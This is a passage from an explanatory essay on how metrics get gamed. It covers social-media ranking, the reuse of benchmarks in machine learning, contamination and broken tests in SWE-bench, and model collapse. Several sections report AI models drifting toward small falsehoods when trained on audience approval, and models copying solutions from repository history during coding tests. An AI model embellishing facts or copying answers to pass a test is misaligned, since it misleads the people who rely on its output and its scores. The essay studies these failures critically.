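Creators then adapted to the new metric. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were "reorienting their posts toward outrage and sensationalism", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The Wall Street Journal (2021), which obtained the internal memos, reported that the heavy weight on reshared posts had made angry voices louder. Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that the posts doing best included junk science and disturbing news, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content" (Newser's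 *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*).

Several creators said they changed what they made, which is good evidence that some did. The ranking change's effect on Facebook as a whole is less clear, because the company changed everyone's feed and left no comparison group. A study of American party groups' posts found that Republican groups benefited after the change, but one of the researchers said that "without the actual algorithm we cannot say what caused the change" (Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*). Facebook defended the new metric as a way to improve people's experience and said that partisan divisions had other, older causes (Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*).

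If Facebook's goal was to connect people, this looks like accidental steering, because comments became a worse sign of friendly contact once publishers and parties started writing posts to provoke them. If the goal was simply to reverse the fall in comments, the metric may have worked as intended. By 2019, parties in the EU, Taiwan and India had told the company that the change had pushed them to be more negative, and Newser reported that concern about losing engagement hindered fixes. By then the problem was largely a social dilemma rather than an accident, since the parties knew what they were doing and disliked it, but any party that stopped would have lost reach to its rivals.

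### Language models that write for an audience

Creators can now use language models to write their posts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when such a model learns from an audience's approval. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, sell a product, campaign for a candidate and post about a news story. For each task, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the preferred messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

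A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table shows the results of the second version.

| Task and type of content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
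| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The best-known result from this work is a 188.6% increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from 1.66% to 4.79%. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9%, even though it became more popular with the audience. The rates in the other eight comparisons all rose, mostly by modest amounts. Typical errors were small embellishments, such as calling a watch case "silicone" when the product description never mentioned silicone, or giving a death toll of 80 instead of 78. The models made these errors despite instructions to be truthful.

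Real people shared some of the simulated audience's preferences. When shown pairs of product descriptions, they chose the trained Llama's over the original's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. El and Zou tested only the sales task with real people, so the social media results come only from simulated readers. Their audience also never changed, and the trained models didn't respond to each other over repeated rounds. The experiment therefore covers the creators' step of the loop, and shows that a writer can drift towards falsehood just by copying the text that won last time.

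### How ranking changes what people see

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 to isolate the effect of ranking on real feeds. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed (the time-ordered feed). They then mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet. The differences below are in standard deviations of the tweets in the time-ordered feed.

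| Measure | Algorithmic feed compared with time order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So for political tweets, engagement did not match what users said they wanted, although for tweets in general the two agreed slightly. The audit can't show when this mismatch began, or whether engagement had once been a better guide to what users wanted.

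Asking users directly has its own drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what they said they wanted to see, the selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also found that the algorithm favored popular posts on the platform, by then called X. They compared the first 100 posts in the algorithmic and time-ordered feeds, using data from several hundred people in the summer of 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the time-ordered one. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organizations (11.3% against 26.7%) and a larger share from political activists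 (27.3% against 21.5%). It also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%) and a slightly larger share of liberal ones (33.0% against 32.0%).

Both comparisons probably miss part of the algorithm's influence, because posts written for the algorithm also appear in the time-ordered feed. If everyone on a platform has learned to write angrier posts, comparing the two feeds on the same day won't reveal the change.

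### Effects on users' opinions

There is stronger evidence that ranking changes what people see than that it changes their minds. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to give some users a time-ordered feed. According to a summary by Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. In a companion experiment, reshared posts amplified political news without detectably changing beliefs or opinions, which counts against the simplest account of Facebook's angry reshares, that they change people's views.

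The main experiment tested what happens when people stop using an algorithm they are used to. Gauthier and colleagues tested both this and what happens when people start using one. They randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the time-ordered feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About 24% had been using the time-ordered feed beforehand.

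For those people, switching the algorithm on moved an index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the political opinions of people who were used to it. Neither change affected which party people supported or how hostile they were to the other party.

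The accounts that people followed help explain the difference. Users who switched to the algorithm started following more conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds if they had switched back. In their time-ordered feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had one earlier. Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the time-ordered feed differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and react differently to the same posts.

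Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed the ranking more selectively. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users. This shifted users' feelings about the opposing party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale. The result shows that seeing more or less hostile material can change these feelings within days, but it doesn't measure the effect of X's own algorithm, which also changes many other things about a feed.

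None of these experiments tested how creators respond to a change in ranking. Changing the feeds of even many thousands of users barely affects how many people see an angry post, so publishers and politicians have no reason to write differently. Milli and colleagues give this as the reason the 2020 experiment could not capture changes in what people produce. To measure creators' response, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language at once and compare it with others where the ranking stayed the same.

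## Research communities reusing the same benchmarks

Researchers who build AI models also adapt their work to a published score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers and a rule for scoring a model's replies. Research teams compare their models on the same few benchmarks for years, read each other's results and copy whatever scored well. This can in theory make the scores meaningless even if no team cheats, but it did surprisingly little harm to the best-known image benchmarks. Some benchmarks for language models have failed for other reasons.

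### Why a test score is reliable once

A model can score perfectly on the examples it learned from just by memorizing them. Researchers therefore set aside some examples before training, called a held-out test set or holdout, and use them only to test the finished model. They want a model that does well on new examples from the same source, and they use accuracy on the holdout as a proxy metric for this.

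Suppose a holdout has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a model would answer 50% of all such questions correctly. Its score on the holdout behaves like the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, which falls between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. This is true only if the model is independent of the holdout, meaning that nobody used those questions to build or choose the model.

Testing many models on one holdout is fairly safe if researchers fix all the models in advance. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for k models and n examples:

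chance that at least one score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 examples and a 5% chance of a larger error, the bound allows an error of 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. For k models and n examples, the error grows roughly like √(log k / n), so adding models increases it very little.

The bound no longer applies when a model depends on earlier scores. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that when a team changes its model after seeing a holdout score, the model becomes dependent on the holdout. The team's public score can then keep improving while its true performance stays the same.

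### How to score 60% on coin tosses

Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide the correct answer to each of the 10,000 questions, so no model can expect to score above 50%. A thousand teams each submit one random list of answers. The luckiest list scores about 51.6%. This is the regressional failure described earlier, and here luck adds only about 1.6 percentage points.

Now another team uses the 1,000 published scores to combine the lists. If a list scored below 50%, the team flips every answer on it, which turns a score of 49.6% into 50.4%. It then answers each question by a majority vote of the lists. After the flips, the average list is right on 50.4% of the questions, so a typical question gets about 504 correct votes. The standard deviation across questions is about 16 votes, so the majority is right on about 60% of them.

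The team has learned nothing that would help with other questions. If every list also included answers to 10,000 questions whose scores nobody had published, the same flips and votes would get about 50% of those questions right.

| Number of lists (k) | Best single list | Flip and vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

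The gain from voting grows like √(k/n) at first, much faster than the gain from picking the best list. Blum and Hardt proved that a similar method, which discards the lists that score below half instead of flipping them, gains at least in proportion to √(k/n). With 1,000 lists, this method would reach about 57%.

None of these teams needs to cheat. Each of the first thousand submitted one list, and the last team used majority voting, a common way to combine models. The published scores connected the teams, because each score gives a little information about the hidden answers, which adds up to a lot over a thousand submissions. The last team may also wrongly believe that its 60% score reflects real accuracy.

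Ordinary research methods can have the same effect as submitting random lists. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and a holdout of 10,000. Each example had 10,000 measurements, all unrelated to the label the analyst wanted to predict. The analyst kept measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them. The resulting model scored over 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. A research community does something similar when each paper keeps the changes that raised its test score and the next paper builds on them.

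A test score, like the sellers' demand curves, is therefore valid only under certain histories. Two identical scores can deserve different amounts of trust, depending on how each team arrived at its model.

### Scores that reveal less

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which researchers can consult only through a program called Thresholdout. For each model, the program compares accuracy on the training data with accuracy on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy, so the researchers learn nothing else about the holdout. If not, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added.

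With a threshold of 4 points, the program returns 72% for a model that scores 72% on the training data and 70% on the holdout, and roughly 50% for a model that scores 63% and 50%. It also varies the threshold slightly at random. Most replies reveal almost nothing about the holdout, so researchers can reuse the holdout many more times. The number of models they can safely check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as not too many fail the check.

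In the experiment with useless measurements, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the measurements contained some information about the label, the analyst still found a good model. The settings were looser than the proof requires, so the experiment is evidence that the method works beyond the proof's conditions.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public competitions, where teams submit answers repeatedly and watch their rank. A team gets a new score only if its latest entry beats its previous best by a set margin; otherwise, it sees the old score again. With a margin of 1 point and scores rounded to the nearest point, a team whose entries score 70.0%, 70.6%, 69.1% and 71.4% sees 70%, 70%, 70% and 71%.

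This defeats the voting trick because the team can't tell which of its lists scored slightly above half. Each record is also harder to beat than the last, so a thousand random lists produce only a handful of new scores.

For any number of entries k, scored on n test examples, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the dependence on n from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is 4.6 percentage points for the original Ladder, 2.5 for the randomized version, and 1 for models fixed in advance.

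Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on 1,785 entries from a real photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary scoring, because the competition had little overfitting to prevent.

### New tests for old benchmarks

That competition was typical. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made the most direct check on reused benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They studied CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade and often tuned their models directly on the test images. Recht and colleagues collected new test images from the same sources, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and every model did worse on the new images.

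| Benchmark and model | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The teams' later models gained more on the new images than on the old ones. Each extra point on the original test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If the teams had mainly been learning quirks of the old test images, their later models should have gained less on the new images.

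Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. Paid workers help choose ImageNet's images by judging whether each photograph matches its label. When the researchers picked the photographs that workers accepted most often, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. When they picked photographs that workers accepted about as often as the original images, models scored about 12 points lower. The researchers had checked the labels in both sets, so the 14-point difference came from which correctly labeled images they included.

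This makes harder images a plausible cause of the drop, but they don't fully explain it. The average acceptance rate was 0.73 in the matched set and 0.71 in the original, so by that measure the new images should have been about equally hard. Recht and colleagues also couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

Kaggle's data allow a cleaner comparison because the site normally splits each test set at random. Teams see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but on the private part only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. Where the top entries may have overfit, the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point. The larger gaps came mostly from competitions with unusual data,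 such as one with a public test set of only 90 examples and another with thousands of examples from just seven people.

One competition drew 35,247 entries on a public test set of 249,344 examples. If that many entries were random guesses on yes-or-no questions, reversing those that scored below 50% and taking a majority vote would raise the public score from 50% to about 62%. For models fixed in advance, the bound on the error is only about half a point. The competition's actual public and private scores agreed closely, even among the top tenth of entries.

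Kaggle teams have a reason to be careful, because the private score decides who wins. A researcher who publishes a record on an ordinary benchmark may never face a second test. The Kaggle result is therefore strong evidence about competitions but somewhat weaker about published research.

### Why reuse did so little damage

Researchers may be following something like the Ladder without realizing it. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who act only on results well above the previous best ignore most of the small, lucky differences that make the voting trick work. Researchers also train models on the same data with similar methods, so they choose from only some of the possible lists of answers and have fewer ways to match the quirks of a test set.

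*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image models were highly similar and that a test set stays reliable for longer when it is reused on similar models. Suppose two models each get 75% of 10,000 questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them is right on about 37.5% of the questions, and the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.61 points from chance alone. If exactly one is right on only 5% of the questions, the standard deviation is 0.22 points. A team that picks the higher-scoring model therefore gains less from luck when the models are similar. Similarity helps protect the benchmark in this way, although it made the hedge funds of 2007 more fragile.

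The number of possible answers also affects how much reusing a test set leads to overfitting, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). A team that learns its answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong also learns the right answer, but with 1,000 classes, 999 possibilities remain. However, the theory mainly covers an analyst who starts with no knowledge of the labels, and a good model can narrow the possibilities to a few. CIFAR-10 also gets less protection because it has only ten classes.

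Recht and colleagues had little evidence for preferring one explanation over another. Model rankings have held up better than scores when the data changed. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a data set called ImageNot, which its makers built from noisy web images to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. ImageNet scores apparently remained valid for deciding which model was better, although adaptive overfitting on ImageNet could have been a large case of accidental steering.

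### What changed with language models

ImageNet researchers generally trained their models on the same images. Language models are trained on huge collections of web text, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular model's training data included the test questions. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compares this to students who prepare for an exam by different amounts, so a worse student can get a higher score. It suggests giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing.

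Many language benchmarks also combine results from a wide range of tasks into one ranking. This makes the ranking less stable, and adding weak models can change the order of the leading models.

Language-model scores can mislead for several reasons that call for different remedies.

| Problem | How it distorts the score | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | Teams use earlier scores on the same test to choose their models | Yes, if they follow normal research practice and believe the result |
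| Contamination | Test questions or answers are in the training data | Often, because developers can collect them by accident. Training on them deliberately, or hiding known contamination, is not. |
| Faulty tests | The scoring rejects correct answers or accepts bad ones | Yes, if the makers of the benchmark simply made a mistake |
| Selective reporting | A developer tests several versions and publishes only the best score | Only if the developer tells readers about the other tests |

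A holdout that reveals less helps with adaptive overfitting, but it can't remove an answer a model has already memorized or repair a faulty test.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both contamination and faulty tests. Its 500 problems come from open-source software projects. A model gets a bug description and the unrepaired code, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 after experts had screened 1,699 problems from an earlier version. AI companies soon reported scores on it as a standard measure of coding ability.

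OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve. Software engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function name that its description never mentioned, so a correct repair could fail just for using another name.

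OpenAI's 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, which would leave little room to measure further progress. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it flawed in its guide *SWE-bench Verified*. It had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors, a smaller share than OpenAI's 16%.

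The problems, their fixes and the projects' release notes are public. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the problem description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included details of that setting from the release notes.

OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems, which is convincing evidence that their training data included some of the material. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems that had appeared in their training data, but its published account doesn't estimate how much this raised their overall scores.

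The two faults make each other worse. A model that understands the bug can still fail because of a hidden requirement, while one that remembers the original repair can meet that requirement without having to infer it. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

This is a clearer case of accidental steering than ImageNet. Programmers published their fixes so that others could use them, the benchmark's makers chose public projects because they were realistic, and AI companies collected public text and code to train better models. OpenAI considers the benchmark to have been a strong signal of progress when it first came out, so it apparently worked as a metric before it failed. These groups' choices interacted mainly through training data, not through teams choosing models by their test scores.

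Passing the tests is also a poor guide to whether people would use the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers of three of the projects reviewed proposed code changes (pull requests, or PRs) for 95 of the 500 problems. They would have rejected many of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. This problem is separate from tests that reject correct repairs, and correcting for one does not correct for the other.

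### A replacement with similar faults

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, where it had found much less contamination. But The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on 8 July. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

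OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated analysis with a human check flagged 200 tasks, while a panel of engineers flagged 249. Many had tests that were too strict or descriptions that left out a requirement. Others had tests so limited that an incomplete fix could pass.

If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. It may have benefited from the limited tests, guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the answer, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

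Some models also copied solutions during the test from the projects' records of past changes. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Removing a question from the training data would not prevent this copying. Epoch AI deletes the records of later changes and blocks network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified, but neither step helps if a model learned the answer before the test began.

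OpenAI blames many of the faults on using material written for another purpose. Programmers usually write tests to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. The company now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Keeping these benchmarks private would reduce contamination but make it harder for outsiders to check them for mistakes.

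### Publishing only the best score

Even without contamination or faulty questions, a developer can gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote to rank them. A small group of companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries.

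In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against the other model. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain, and the simulated versions presumably differed in quality as well. If ten equally good versions have normally distributed scores, the best is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, so a 100-point gain from luck alone would require a standard deviation of about 65 points.

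Choosing the best of ten different models is ordinary product development. The chosen model's score becomes misleading when readers compare it with the score of a company that had only one try. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports tests on the real Arena, which showed that submitting several versions can raise a company's best score even when the versions are identical or nearly identical.

A company that withholds nine scores knows about them, whereas a team can overfit without noticing. Withholding scores can also become a social dilemma, because a company that publishes its first score will tend to rank below rivals that publish their best of ten. If companies had to disclose every version they tested, readers could make some allowance for luck. For versions fixed in advance, readers would need only the number of versions, k, and the size of the test, n, to apply the √(log k / n) rule.

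## AI-generated text and images in web training data

SWE-bench Verified failed partly because AI companies train their models on public text and code, which included the benchmark's answers. These companies now also collect a growing amount of AI-written text. In experiments, models that learn only from earlier models' output gradually stop producing rare kinds of text and can end up writing nonsense. The danger is much smaller when developers keep human writing in the training data, and nobody has publicly shown that AI-written web pages have made a deployed model worse.

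### How AI output reaches the next model

AI text is on the web largely because it is cheap to produce. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, contrasts it with paying a person hundreds of dollars to write content. Companies publish articles to attract visitors who might become customers. Other people use a model to tidy up a post or to write in a language they don't speak well. None of these pages makes a noticeable difference to the web on its own.

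Many AI developers then train on the same web. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) found that the GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi models all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers have published fewer details about their training data since 2023, perhaps because of copyright lawsuits, but their documents suggest they still collect online text for each new model.

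A developer wants a model that can handle whatever people write or ask about, and trains it to improve a proxy metric, which is how well it predicts the collected text. This works as long as the collected text is a fair sample of human writing. AI-generated pages shift the sample towards what existing models write, so a new model can get better at predicting the sample while getting worse at predicting human writing. Developers are therefore coupled through data, because the output of one developer's model can end up in another's training set.

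### Why rare cases disappear first

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation of models produces output that pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare cases (the tails of the data). In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

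The main cause is sampling error. Suppose one in every 1,000 bird descriptions is about an albatross, and a model learns from a random sample of 1,000 descriptions. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no albatross descriptions. If it contains none, the model never writes about albatrosses, and neither does any later model that learns only from its output. If it contains two, the next model writes about albatrosses too often, but later samples can correct that.

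Shumailov and colleagues show that if sampling is the only source of error, every description is eventually about the same bird. Each bird's chance of being that bird equals its original share, so the albatross has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

A model that is too limited to represent the data adds another kind of error. Suppose the data form two equal bell curves centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, but the model can represent only one bell curve. Its best fit is a wide curve centred on 0. About 25% of the model's output then falls between −1 and 1, compared with only 2% of the real data. More data would not fix this. The training procedure can also cause errors, because it may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data and a flexible model. These errors can partly cancel out, but Shumailov and colleagues found that they more often build up over generations.

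### Refitting a bell curve 100 times

A single bell curve shows how fast sampling error can build up. Each generation draws n values from the previous generation's curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean does, so the variance comes out too small on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n. With 100 values, the factor is 0.99:

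expected variance after t generations = 0.99^t × original variance

| Generations | Expected variance left, 100 values each time | Expected variance left, 10,000 values each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.0% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95.1% |

After 100 generations with 100 values each, about half of all runs have less than 13% of the original variance left. The average is higher, at 37%, because a few runs have much more left. The centre of the curve also shifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

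Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still converges to zero with probability 1. It shrinks in nearly every run, while an ever smaller share of runs with enormous variance keeps the average constant.

The table's last column is more encouraging. Web crawls contain billions of pages, and at that scale sampling error is little threat to common words and well-known facts. A fact that appears on only three or four pages is still as vulnerable as the albatross.

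### Experiments with text and images

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the articles, the model wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial data set as large as the original. They trained the next model on that data set and repeated the process for nine generations. They scored each model by its perplexity on real text, which rises as the model's predictions get worse.

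Training on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on no real articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In a separate set of runs, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly.

Later models mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled passage on church architecture, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition did not explain the decline, because penalizing repeated phrases made the later models even worse.

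The experiment shows that collapse can happen within a few generations, but its conditions were harsh. The model was tiny, and in the main runs each generation's data replaced all the earlier data. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable text and may have sped up the loss of unusual text.

Sina Alemohammad and colleagues ran similar loops with image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, first released in 2023. MAD stands for model autophagy disorder, named after mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed made from other cattle. Some generators learned only from the previous generation's images, some also kept the original real images, and some received new real images every time. Quality or variety declined unless each generation received enough new real images. Keeping the original real images only delayed the decline. People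 tend to post only their best AI images, and the study found that this kind of selection preserved quality but reduced variety faster. *Model Collapse* (2026) describes a similar test of the image generator Stable Diffusion that began with a half-corrupted data set. The generated images visibly degraded as pixel noise built up over repeated rounds.

### Adding data instead of replacing them

Developers normally keep their old data when they collect more. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that replacing each generation's data with the latest synthetic (model-generated) data tended to cause collapse. Adding the synthetic data to everything collected before avoided collapse in models of several sizes and designs.

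A model that estimates a single number shows why. Suppose a batch of data gives an estimate whose error has a variance of 1. The first model learns from a real batch, and each model then generates a new batch centred on its own estimate. If the next model sees only the new batch, it inherits all the earlier error and adds more of its own, so the variance after n generations is n. If it averages every batch so far, the latest batch gets only 1/n of the weight and adds only 1/n² to the variance:

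variance after n generations = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generation | Error variance, latest batch only | Error variance, all batches kept | Error variance if every batch were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

According to Vu and colleagues, later work claims that the π²/6 limit holds for all models. They also studied a version in which the training set stays the same size, which better fits developers' limited computing budgets. In their theory, the error stays bounded if the original real data keeps any fixed weight, and grows without limit only if that data has no weight.

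The last two columns of the table suggest that both sides of the argument are partly right. Keeping all the data prevents a catastrophe, but the hundredth model is still less accurate than the first, despite having 100 times as much data. It would have been far more accurate if all that data were real. The web falls somewhere between these columns, because people continue to write and post new text.

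### The dispute over the word "collapse"

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued that mixing in real data is not enough to prevent model collapse. For a regression problem, they proved that larger training sets can stop improving a model even if only 1% of the data are synthetic. A simple average shows why. If real data average 50 and synthetic data average 40, a set that is 1% synthetic will average about 49.9 however large it gets. The error is small but permanent, and how much it matters depends on how accurate the model would otherwise be.

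Dohmatob and colleagues therefore use "collapse" to mean a halt in improvement, whereas Shumailov and colleagues mean a progressive loss of rare cases. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a stricter version, "total collapse". In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues counted eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict. They concluded that several of the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic conditions, such as discarding all earlier data, and that developers can easily avoid them. Schaeffer also worked on the paper with Gerstgrasser, so the two papers' conclusions are not independent.

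Much of the disagreement goes away once the definition is clear. Repeatedly replacing training data with model output ruins models, but hardly anyone expects a developer to do this. It is harder to tell whether AI text makes each new gigabyte of web data less useful, and showing that error stays bounded doesn't answer that question.

### Models that learn from one another

Most of these experiments train each model on the output of its predecessor, but the web contains the output of many such lines of models. Vu and colleagues studied the case of several developers who each have some private data and all retrain on their models' pooled output. They fine-tuned three copies of a small language model, one on physics, chemistry and biology questions, one on school mathematics questions, and one on school science questions. The models then learned from one another's answers for 15 generations.

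At first, each model was much worse at the others' subjects than at its own. In one pairing, one model's loss was about 3 on a subject where the specialist's was about 2. When half of the training data came from the shared pool, the gap disappeared. The models had gained knowledge they lacked and become more alike.

A simplified version of the theory shows how these effects go together. Suppose each developer estimates the same number from private real data, with an error variance of 1, and the developers' errors are unrelated. They retrain repeatedly, giving a fixed weight to the pooled latest output and the rest to their own real data. The errors settle at the following levels:

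| Weight on AI output | Error variance, one developer alone | Error variance, each of four developers | Correlation between two of the four developers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 1.32 | 0.99 |

At 50%, each of the four developers benefits from the others' private data without seeing it, which halves its model's error variance. But the remaining errors are similar across the models, so comparing one model's answer with another's is less likely to reveal them. At 90%, the four models make almost identical errors, and each is less accurate than it was at the start.

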